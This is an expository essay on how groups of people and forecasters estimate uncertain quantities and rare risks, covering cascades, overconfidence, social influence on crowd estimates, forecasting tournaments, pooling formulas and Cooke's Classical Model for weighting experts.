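Zollman's review finds no simple relationship between how connected a community is and how accurate its beliefs are. Across very different models of search, however, a recurring result is that diversity of opinion or behaviour helps with hard problems and does little for easy ones. Several laboratory experiments support this. But preserving diversity slows consensus and can polarize a community. Modellers often have to guess how people respond to one another, and many of the models' predictions about whole groups remain untested. Rosenstock and colleagues add that nobody knows which real communities resemble which models.

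Parts of catastrophic risk resemble the bandit model, because different researchers can collect separate data on how often laboratories leak viruses or how often warning systems raise false alarms about nuclear attack. These questions can also be hard in Rosenstock and colleagues' sense, with few researchers and little data. The Zollman effect could therefore matter here, if it matters anywhere in practice. But it involves delay, and a community trying to prevent a disaster may have less time than a ring of doctors.

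Doctors in the model learn faster together because each treats different patients. Forecasters estimating the probability of the catastrophe itself all observe the same history, so ten of them learn no more than one from a century without a man-made pandemic. A person who began evenly divided between estimates of 0.1% and 10% per century would need 44 such centuries to become 99% sure of the lower figure, and better communication can't shorten that time.

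It is therefore doubtful that stubbornness helps a community estimate the overall probability. In Gabriel and O'Connor's model, bias helps because new results keep arriving until one side gives way. Without new results, stubborn forecasters keep their estimates. Forecasters who debated catastrophic risks in a 2022 tournament did not converge. One would expect this from the models if feedback is weak, but it would also happen if each side had good reasons for its view.

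Cascades fit better because they need no feedback, and rare risks make them worse. Suppose the regulators all start with a 1% chance that the technology is dangerous, and rejecting it is worthwhile only above 5%. A study that points to danger and is right 70% of the time raises the estimate to 2.3%, so every regulator approves, even one whose study is alarming. If 70 of a hundred regulators had alarming studies, all hundred would still approve. Two alarming studies together would have raised the estimate above the threshold, to 5.2%, so the second could have changed the decision if the regulators had announced their probabilities.

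A catastrophe also changes who is harmed by overconfidence. In Bernardo and Welch's model, an entrepreneur who is wrong fails alone, and everyone else learns from the failure. If the dissenter is a laboratory director who is wrongly sure that an experiment is safe, other people bear the loss and may not survive to learn from it. The models support letting overconfident people publish unpopular estimates and test unpopular theories, but not letting them run dangerous experiments on their own judgement.

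## Experiments on groups of estimators

The models depend on assumptions about how confident people are in their own information and how much they change their estimates when others disagree. Experiments can test these assumptions because the experimenter knows the right answer. Nobody knows the true risk of a catastrophe, so most of the tasks concern ordinary facts, such as the length of a border or the calories in a meal.

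### How often a 90% range contains the truth

In the classic test of overconfidence, people give a range for each of many unknown quantities, and researchers count how many ranges contain the true figure. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), gave this test to business students at Harvard, with questions that included annual egg production in the United States. The students were supposed to be 98% sure of each range, so about 2% of the ranges should have missed, but about 43% did. Students who had to be 99.8% sure missed nearly as often. After Alpert and Raiffa showed students their results and tested them again, about a fifth of the ranges still missed.

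Later studies found similar results. Moore and Healy report that 90% ranges usually contain the truth less than half the time. Part of this gap is a statistical effect. If someone's ranges are the right width on average but vary by chance, the narrow ones lose more hits than the wide ones gain, so the person looks overconfident. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) separated this effect from real overconfidence and found that the main cause was ranges that were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

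If that figure applied to risk estimates, an adviser who put the chance of a pandemic between 0.5% and 5% would have given a range only 40% as wide as it should be on a logarithmic scale. The proper range would be 0.09% to 28%. Nobody has shown that the figure carries over from trivia to catastrophes, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to do better on questions where they never learn the answer.

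In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates: What Does Expertise Buy You?*, Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv (2008) asked information technology professionals and students at a Californian university to give ranges for quantities related to the technology industry and the university, so each group was expert on only one topic. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they missed it about as often as the novices' ranges did. Both groups had expected experts to miss much less often. A government should therefore trust the middle of a specialist's range more than the middle of a layperson's, but should not be more confident that the specialist's range contains the truth.

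How experimenters ask for a range also affects the result. Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen, in *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (2005), had people produce 90% ranges and then asked how likely the ranges were to contain the truth. Some answers were 50% or less. The ranges were also about equally wide whatever confidence level people were asked for. Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability of a given range instead of producing one. Many people who give a 90% range therefore don't believe it has a 90% chance of containing the truth. An official could learn a lot by asking an adviser how likely it is that the truth lies outside the range the adviser just gave.

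### Cascades with real players

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested information cascades with 72 students in groups of six. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held one light and two dark. The experimenters chose an urn at random without telling the students which. Each student in turn privately drew a ball, put it back and publicly guessed the urn, winning $2 if correct. A student who relied on the ball alone would be right two times in three.

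If the first two students both guess the mostly light urn, a third who draws a dark ball should still guess light, because the odds favour that urn 2 to 1. Most students did this. In the main version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses were lopsided enough to outweigh a draw of the other colour. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

A group of six is too small to show how much a cascade can reduce accuracy. If everyone reasons correctly, and a player whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own ball, the sixth player is right about 77% of the time, compared with 79% for someone who saw all six balls. In theory, the large losses occur in communities of hundreds, where a cascade leaves nearly all the evidence unused.

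In longer games, real cascades seem more fragile than theoretical ones. Jacob Goeree, Thomas Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, ran sequences of 20 and 40 players. Cascades started quickly, but soon a player went by their own ball instead of copying the others and broke the cascade. New ones then formed, often on the correct urn. Georg Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* and looked at situations where players would have done better to follow others and ignore their own information. There, they earned 53% of the money available, barely more than they would have got by guessing at random.

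The players thus resembled Bernardo and Welch's entrepreneurs, who lose money by trusting themselves too much but give everyone else useful information. That is mildly good news for expert communities, but the players knew exactly how reliable each ball was and that everyone else's ball was just as reliable. An expert who hears that twenty colleagues are unworried doesn't know how good the evidence behind their views is, and may follow them either more readily or less readily than the players followed each other.

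### Seeing other people's estimates

Experts usually exchange numbers or arguments, and researchers have disputed whether this helps since Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* that it did harm. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006, and had them answer each question five times. Between answers, some students saw their group's average estimate, some saw every estimate in their group, and a control group saw nothing. When students saw others' answers, their estimates became more alike, but the group averages did not become more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the remaining spread, where an official would be less likely to look for it, and the students became more confident.

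The psychologist Simon Farrell replied in a letter the same year that the individual students had nevertheless improved. Both findings can be true at once. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, derive the relationship from the same algebra as the diversity prediction theorem:

change in average individual error = change in group error + change in variance.

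Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 150, and say 100, 140 and 240. After talking, they say 135, 155 and 205. Their average has moved from 160 to 165, so its squared error has risen from 100 to 225. But the average of their individual squared errors has fallen from 3,567 to 1,092, because the extreme estimates have moved closer to the others.

Pilgrim and Becker checked this on data from six published experiments, covering 2,236 trials, each with one group answering one question. Diversity fell in 90% of the trials, and individuals usually improved even where the group's average got worse. In a separate experiment, reported in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (Vande Kerckhove and colleagues, 2016), people in groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds and saw one another's answers between rounds. The median error, on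 a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and only to 9.8 after the second.

Whether an official should let advisers talk before they answer depends on who will use the answers. If each adviser will act alone, as a laboratory director does, talking will probably help. If the official will pool the estimates, advisers who have talked will already have partly pooled their views, with weights she can't see.

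Those hidden weights can also improve the group's average. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people recruited online, in groups of 40. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control group. In the decentralized network, everybody saw the answers of the same number of others. In the centralized network, one person was connected to everybody. The control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's. The tasks included guessing the calories in a meal. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in the decentralized networks and got worse in the centralized ones.

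The proposed mechanism is that more accurate people revise less. Suppose a meal contains 400 calories and three people guess 450, 750 and 900, which average 700. The person at 450 knows something about food and moves only a tenth of the way towards the average, to 475. The other two are guessing and move halfway, to 725 and 800. The new average is 667, which is closer to the truth, although nobody knew who was right. Now suppose the first two can see only the guess of 900, and the person who made it doesn't move. They move by the same fractions as before, to 495 and 825, and the average rises to 740. The network would have helped if the person at the centre had been the one who knew about food, so whether a centralized group improves depends on who happens to be at the centre.

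Pilgrim and Becker split the effect into two parts. The group does better when accurate people have more influence and worse when people with typical guesses do. Giving accurate people too much influence can also hurt, because the best guesser is often less accurate than the group's average guess. Even an expert should give some weight to a less accurate crowd. If her typical error is a third of the crowd's and the errors are independent, she does best by giving her own estimate 90% of the weight and the crowd's 10%, which cuts her typical error by about 5%.

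Two other papers limit how far the results from calorie counts generalize. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* attributes some of the conflicting findings to how the first guesses were distributed before discussion. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) point out that when most of a crowd errs in the same direction, discussion draws people toward a wrong value and makes the result look like agreement. They propose using the people who resist influence to correct the estimate.

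That proposal and the mechanism of Becker and his co-authors both need people to have some idea of how good their own guesses are. Someone who has counted calories knows she has that experience, but a person estimating the chance of a man-made pandemic has never been marked right or wrong on such a question, so her stubbornness may reflect temperament more than knowledge. Decentralized networks do improve estimates, but the cause of that improvement may be missing when people estimate unknown risks.

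### Confident people and what they miss

Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, studied who resists influence and how resisting it hurts their accuracy. They ran their experiment in France and a similar one in Japan. The French data consist of 186 pairs of estimates for each of 29 questions, many about social, geographical or astronomical quantities so large that people's answers differed by several powers of ten. Each person gave an estimate, saw the geometric mean of the last one or three answers in the sequence, and answered again.

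The participants did not know that the sequence also contained "virtual experts", answers inserted by the researchers that were always exactly right. These made up 0%, 20%, 43% or 80% of the sequence, which let the researchers control how good the social information was.

They measured each person's response with a number S, defined by

final estimate = (first estimate)^(1 − S) × (social information)^S.

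At S = 0 people keep their own answer, and at S = 1 they adopt the group's. The median S was 0.34. A person with that value who first guesses 1 million and then sees a group answer of 100 million will revise to about 4.8 million, which is about a third of the way from one to the other on a logarithmic scale. People moved further when the group's answer was further from their own, up to a gap of about two and a half powers of ten. Some overshot the group's answer or moved away from it.

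The people who kept their answers were the most accurate before they saw the group's answer, and confidence generally went with accuracy. But they gained nothing from the good information around them. Once virtual experts made up 43% of the sequence, people who adopted the group's answer or went beyond it finished closer to the truth than those who kept their own, even though the adopters had started out among the least accurate. At 80%, the adopters were almost perfect. The Japanese experiment gave similar results. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) later found that accuracy improved about as much when people saw every answer as when they saw only the average.

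These results show that confident people lose accuracy by keeping their own answers when others know the truth. With no virtual experts, the centre of the group's answers did not improve significantly, and keeping one's own answer was not a serious mistake. A panel on an unprecedented catastrophe is closer to that condition than to the one with 80% experts. Its confident members lose the most accuracy if colleagues have run a relevant study, and little if everyone has read the same reports.

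The French data also bear on pooling. Jayles and colleagues found that when people know almost nothing about a quantity, the logarithms of their answers follow something close to a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with so many extreme values that it has no mean. The average of a hundred draws from it is as widely scattered as a single draw, while the median is much less scattered. If forecasts of a catastrophe are distributed this way, the logarithmic pool, which averages log odds, is no more reliable than one panel member picked at random, and the median is the better choice. They may not be, since Jayles and colleagues asked about large quantities, not small probabilities. But an analyst with a big enough panel can check the distribution before choosing a formula.

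### When groups vote

Governments often need a yes-or-no answer from their advisers. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, studied how social influence affects such answers, using a new experiment and data from three older ones. They found that influence tends to enlarge the initial majority, whether or not it is right.

When people see only one another's votes, a majority tends to grow because its members seldom switch. Suppose 60 of 100 experts vote that a technology is safe. If 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority change their minds, 6 people leave the majority and 12 join it, so it grows to 66. It would shrink only if its members switched more than two-thirds as often as the minority. An official who asks for a second vote after discussion will therefore usually see more support for the first result, and may mistake this for stronger evidence.

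Exchanging estimates before a vote doesn't reliably prevent a group from making the wrong decision. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith imagine a committee deciding whether to build some software or buy it for $100,000, when building would cost less. Before discussion, the average guess for the cost of building is $132,500, and 60% vote to buy. Afterwards, the average falls to $120,000, which is closer to the true cost, but 80% now wrongly vote to buy because two members whose guesses were just below $100,000 have moved above it.

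This qualifies the theoretical case for asking experts for numbers, since doing so no longer protects a group once somebody turns the numbers into votes. They advise keeping people independent if a vote is unavoidable, and otherwise letting them learn from each other and basing the decision on the estimate. A committee that must judge whether a risk exceeds 1% should therefore report its pooled probability instead of a show of hands.

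### How the question changes a tiny probability

People in all these experiments understood the scale they were answering on, but many people may not understand a scale of very small probabilities. Alongside its 2022 tournament on catastrophic risk, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether members of the public would change their estimates after seeing the known probabilities of some rare events. It asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions it had put to experts and to superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. Later it questioned the same group again in a different format. It first gave them examples of probabilities, from a coin toss to a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

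| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The answers for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, although the respondents had learned nothing new about extinction between the two answers. In the 1,000-unit disaster used earlier, the first answer would justify spending up to 50 units on prevention, and the second would justify spending less than a ten-thousandth of a unit.

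Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the result in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the institute removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability they had been shown. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything on your list". The percentage question can instead produce estimates that are too high, since somebody who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number. Karger mentioned Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15%.

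The experiment can't show which answer is closer to the truth, or whether the examples or the "1 in X" format had more effect, because both changed together. In earlier laboratory studies of everyday hazards, the choice of scale alone ("1 in X" or "X in 100,000") changed people's estimates a great deal, even when they were shown comparison risks. There is also reason to doubt the lower figure, because mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but 1 in 15 million from all causes together is still a very confident answer.

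Reporting only a median adds to the confusion. If one respondent in ten had still answered 20% on the second occasion, the linear pool would have been at least 2%, whatever the other nine said. A survey of tiny probabilities should publish the full spread of answers and put the question to different people in at least two formats. The gap between the results from each format measures error that the usual margins of error, which are based only on the number of respondents, leave out.

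Agreement between surveys is also weaker evidence than it seems. The public's 5% lay between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%, but the public's figure did not hold when the question was worded differently. The groups may have agreed partly because they all answered in percentages.

Researchers can test formats on risks with known frequencies. The institute has begun such an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, and Karger said that with a few hundred people's answers, some formats were already producing more accurate estimates than others. Asking for quantities instead of probabilities may also help. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked the same people for both and found quantile forecasts more reliable. For a pandemic, a quantile question would ask for the death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded,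 instead of the probability that the toll exceeds 10% of humanity. People then don't have to write down a tiny number, although they still have to imagine what a 1% chance means.

When Karger spoke in 2024, the institute had not yet repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees commented under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that they expected a smaller effect on these groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If the format moved experts by a factor of 100, their estimate of the chance of extinction would fall from 6% to 0.06%.

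## What checked forecasts show about experts and crowds

Researchers can check answers to laboratory questions immediately, but they have to wait to check forecasts of wars, elections and eruptions. Several research programmes have now compared large numbers of real forecasts with what happened.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political and economic experts, and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts usually rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. In one example from the book, the outcomes are that a country's economic growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

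A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* reports that the 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. Someone who thought an outcome 4% likely might have rounded it down to 0, so a few of the "impossible" events should have happened, but not 15%.

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ones and change their minds more readily. In another review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that foxes were better calibrated and better at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Simple rules that extended the recent past into the future beat the experts, and statistical models beat the experts by much more.

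The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts. One benchmark was a "chimp" that gives all three outcomes the same chance. This is harder to beat than it sounds, because the question writers had already narrowed the possibilities to three plausible answers. Tetlock and his co-authors later wrote in *Long range subjective probability* that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

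### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments between five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its volunteers made over a million forecasts of more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) credits the project's success to finding talented forecasters, training them in probability, putting them in teams, grouping the best of them together, and pooling forecasts with a better formula.

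Frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of a forecaster's accuracy. In training, people were taught to look for several comparable groups of past events before considering the details of a case. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and the teams did better in all four years. This fits the experiments in which discussion improved individual answers.

At the end of each year, the project labelled the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. They stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, whereas if they had just been lucky, their scores would have fallen back towards the average the next year. When Mellers and colleagues rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, accuracy fell significantly, so the superforecasters could tell a 20% event from a 25% one.

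The popular claim that superforecasters did about 30% better than intelligence analysts with classified information comes from a comparison by Goldstein and colleagues. The winning forecast pooled predictions from thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters, while the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, so much of the 30% may be due to the pooling formula.

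For likely events, the tournament's scoring also rewarded forecasts that were too extreme. It averaged each forecaster's Brier scores over the days a question stayed open, and a question closed as soon as the event happened. Suppose a minister has a 50% chance of resigning in each of the next two months, if still in office. The chance of a resignation within two months is 75%. But the first month's forecast makes up the whole score if he resigns that month and only half of it if he stays longer, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 83% in the first month. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) estimates that the Good Judgment Project would still have won without a 10% to 20% advantage from this scoring rule.

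### Which way of pooling did best

The project's best formula was a logarithmic pool that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and then extremized the result. Mellers and colleagues report that it beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. The control group was made up of different people, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the formula.

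Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, made a cleaner comparison by applying different formulas to the same forecasts, made by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. The extremized logarithmic pool had the best Brier score. Without extremizing, the logarithmic pool still beat the linear pool and the median, though some more complex methods did better. The best exponent for extremizing was very uncertain, somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.9. At the lower end, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 73%, and at the upper end it becomes 97%.

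Forecasting websites later provided many more questions. These are the scores on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with more weight on recent forecasts:

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized from 50% (a = 1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

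The order matches Satopää and colleagues' result. The last row uses an exponent from Neyman and Roughgarden's theory to move the pool away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes". Its scores support the idea that extremizing should start from what people would believe without special information, but nobody knew the 36% in advance. With the same exponent and a starting point of 50%, which needs no hindsight, the scores were 0.111 and 0.351.

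The formula for combining forecasts mattered less than the choice of forecasts. Counting old and new forecasts equally worsens the logarithmic pool's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.130, a larger increase than switching to the linear pool causes.

Heavier extremizing didn't help. On a slightly smaller set of Metaculus questions, a = 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.371 to 0.387, because the few confident misses received much larger penalties. Much of the earlier gain seems to come from the years before 2020, when Metaculus's forecasts were too cautious. Over a later run of about 200 questions, an exponent fitted to the previous 100 did at most marginally better than a plain logarithmic pool.

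This is expected on a site where people see the current crowd forecast before giving their own, since forecasters who share information need less extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows mathematically that the pool should sometimes move towards the middle. Recent practice also extremizes less. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), which reanalyses 694,442 forecasts from all four years of the tournament, uses a = 1.5, lower than any of the values that Baron and colleagues estimated.

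Forecasts by language models may still improve with a correction of this kind. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus and others, cites a test in which rescaling the models' log odds improved their Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. It also reports that among the winning bots in a 2025 contest, those that limited how high or low a forecast could go tended to do better. The models may therefore be placing their moderate forecasts too close to 50% and their most extreme ones too close to 0% or 100%.

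### The Classical Model, step by step

Geopolitical forecasting tournaments can weight people by their track records because the same people answer hundreds of questions. A panel of specialists usually meets once, to estimate something that nobody can check for years. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model in the 1980s for this situation. Panels have used it to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease, a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat and the melting of ice sheets.

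Analysts first write roughly ten to fifteen calibration questions from the experts' own field. The analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Each expert then gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every calibration question and for the questions the panel was called to answer. These percentiles divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

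The analysts then compute a score for statistical accuracy, which is Cooke's name for calibration on these questions. Let pᵢ be the share of true answers that should fall in band i and sᵢ the share that did. The mismatch is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

For N questions, the analysts compare 2N·D with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

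A second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated the expert's ranges are. If rᵢ is the share of the plausible span that band i covers, it is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

averaged over the questions. Narrow ranges score high whether or not they contain the truth.

Suppose ten calibration questions all have answers between 0 and 100, and the true answers are 10, 30, 40, 46, 48, 52, 54, 57, 60 and 90. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each of three experts give the same range every time, with 50 as the middle estimate:

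| Expert | 90% range | Truths inside | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 15 to 85 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.096 |
| Eve | 35 to 65 | 7 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.249 |
| Frank | 45 to 55 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 |

Frank has the narrowest ranges, but a calibrated expert would do as badly as he did only about twice in a thousand tries. Analysts exclude experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off, which they choose so that the pooled answer scores as well as possible on the calibration questions. Suppose the cut-off excludes Frank. The others are weighted in proportion to the product of their statistical accuracy and informativeness scores, which gives Grace 28% and Eve 72%. Eve is less well calibrated than Grace, but her misses are within the range of ordinary bad luck and her ranges give the government far more information.

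The analysts then use these weights in a linear pool. If Grace's answers to the real question imply a 10% chance of a serious accident, Eve's imply 5% and Frank's imply 40%, equal weights give a pooled estimate of 18% and performance weights give 6.4%.

### Whether performance weights hold up

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate. These experts were answering questions about their own fields, so the result agrees with the laboratory finding that expertise doesn't stop people from giving ranges that are too narrow. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that within a panel, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

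Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, and the typical score was more than three times as high. But this test is in-sample, meaning that the analysts scored the pool on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which favours performance weighting. They usually can't score it on the real questions, because the answers aren't available.

Colson and Cooke therefore split the calibration questions. With ten questions, they set the weights using eight, scored the pooled forecast on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the two. Performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies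 with 530 experts, and performance weights scored better in 42.

Performance weights scored better than equal weights because they were more informative. Their average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. In Colson and Cooke's data, performance weights were about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. For most engineering decisions, the narrower ranges are worth the lower accuracy score, but a government that mainly fears the far end of the range might reasonably keep the wider ranges.

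Critics have questioned how performance weights were tested and whether they are worth the effort. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated this test on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, then on 40 studies and found no significant advantage.

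Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, so the pooled forecast is 50%. Without one of the tails, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. The same happens with a missing head, so the pool looks bad on every toss even though its 50% forecast is exactly right. The argument is sound, and holding out two questions instead of one doesn't remove the bias, so the method of testing probably did not inflate the 42 wins out of 49.

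Good scores might also reflect luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If experts differed only by luck, the gaps between best and worst would be similar in the shuffled and real panels. The gaps were not similar, and the odds of seeing such differences by chance were below one in a million.

Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his co-authors. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, applied the Classical Model to a different group's panel, which had forecast 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef. Performance weights could improve the forecasts but were not guaranteed to, and Hemming and colleagues leave decision-makers to judge whether the gain justifies the work. Equal weights need no calibration questions, and groups of five to twelve people get most of the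 benefit of averaging. In one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, on San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights however many questions the analysts used to set them.

The calibration questions must also draw on the same knowledge as the real question. If that question is about a melting ice sheet, analysts can ask experts about recent measurements of the ice. It is much harder to write ten answerable questions that show who is good at judging the chance of human extinction.

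### Errors that averaging does not remove

The usual argument for a bigger crowd is that more of its members' errors cancel out. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) tested this on 40 panels of at least ten experts each, who had made 10,189 forecasts of 586 quantities. He measured each error as a multiple of the true value, so a forecast of 300 has an error of 2 if the true value is 100.

The errors were extremely fat-tailed. As in the French experiment on guessing large quantities, extreme values turned up too often for an average to stabilize. The same thing happens if you draw random numbers between 0 and 1 and divide 1 by each. About one result in a thousand exceeds 1,000, about one in a million exceeds a million, and each of these rare results can shift the average of everything before it. In Cooke's data, the running average error kept jumping as he added more forecasts. Averaging a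 panel's middle estimates was hardly better than picking one expert at random, and larger panels tended to have larger average errors.

The accuracy of a combined forecast depends greatly on what analysts average. When US health officials asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, the average of their middle estimates was 533, but the true number was 200. Cooke and colleagues instead averaged the experts' whole distributions and took the middle of the result, which was close to 200 with both equal weights and performance weights. Across their 49 studies, the average error was 1,472 times the true value for averaged middle estimates, 3.8 times for equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times for performance-weighted ones. A few absurd forecasts account for most of the first figure. By a measure that outliers hardly affect, the averaged middle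 estimates were about 1.65 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted forecasts.

Averaging the ends of people's ranges is a related mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that each expert thinks has at most a 10% chance of containing the true value. A linear pool, which averages their probability distributions, keeps both possibilities.

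Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should not combine single-number estimates from several experts. More experts and more diversity made the combined estimates worse, but both helped when experts gave probability distributions. The warning applies directly to estimates of death tolls or accident rates. It matters less for probabilities, except in a logarithmic pool, where one extreme forecast can move the result a long way.

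Cooke also checked whether agreement is a sign that a panel is right. Across the 40 panels, agreement about which ranges should contain the truth had almost no overall relationship with statistical accuracy. Experts who agreed with their colleagues tended to be the accurate ones in panels that were accurate on the whole, and the inaccurate ones in panels that were not. An official who sees twenty specialists agree therefore learns little about whether they are right unless she already has evidence of the panel's accuracy.

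### Rare events in simulated worlds

None of these records provides much evidence about rare events, because too few such events happen. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by asking 24 language models to forecast events in simulated worlds that researchers can replay. They ran an open-source version of the game SimCity, paused it, and gave the models a written report on the city. The models then estimated the chance of events such as disasters within the next three to ten game years. Lee and colleagues replayed each paused city 1,000 times with different random numbers to measure how likely each event was.

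On 940 questions where the true probability was above zero but no more than 5%, every model's forecasts were too high on average. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Every model would have scored better by answering 5% each time, although the models didn't know that the true probabilities were in that range. More capable models overestimated less. In a strategy game modelled on Civilization, the models' average forecasts were 13% to 34% for events whose true probabilities averaged 2%. The models that did best on rare events in the game gave low forecasts for everything, which made them less accurate on likelier events.

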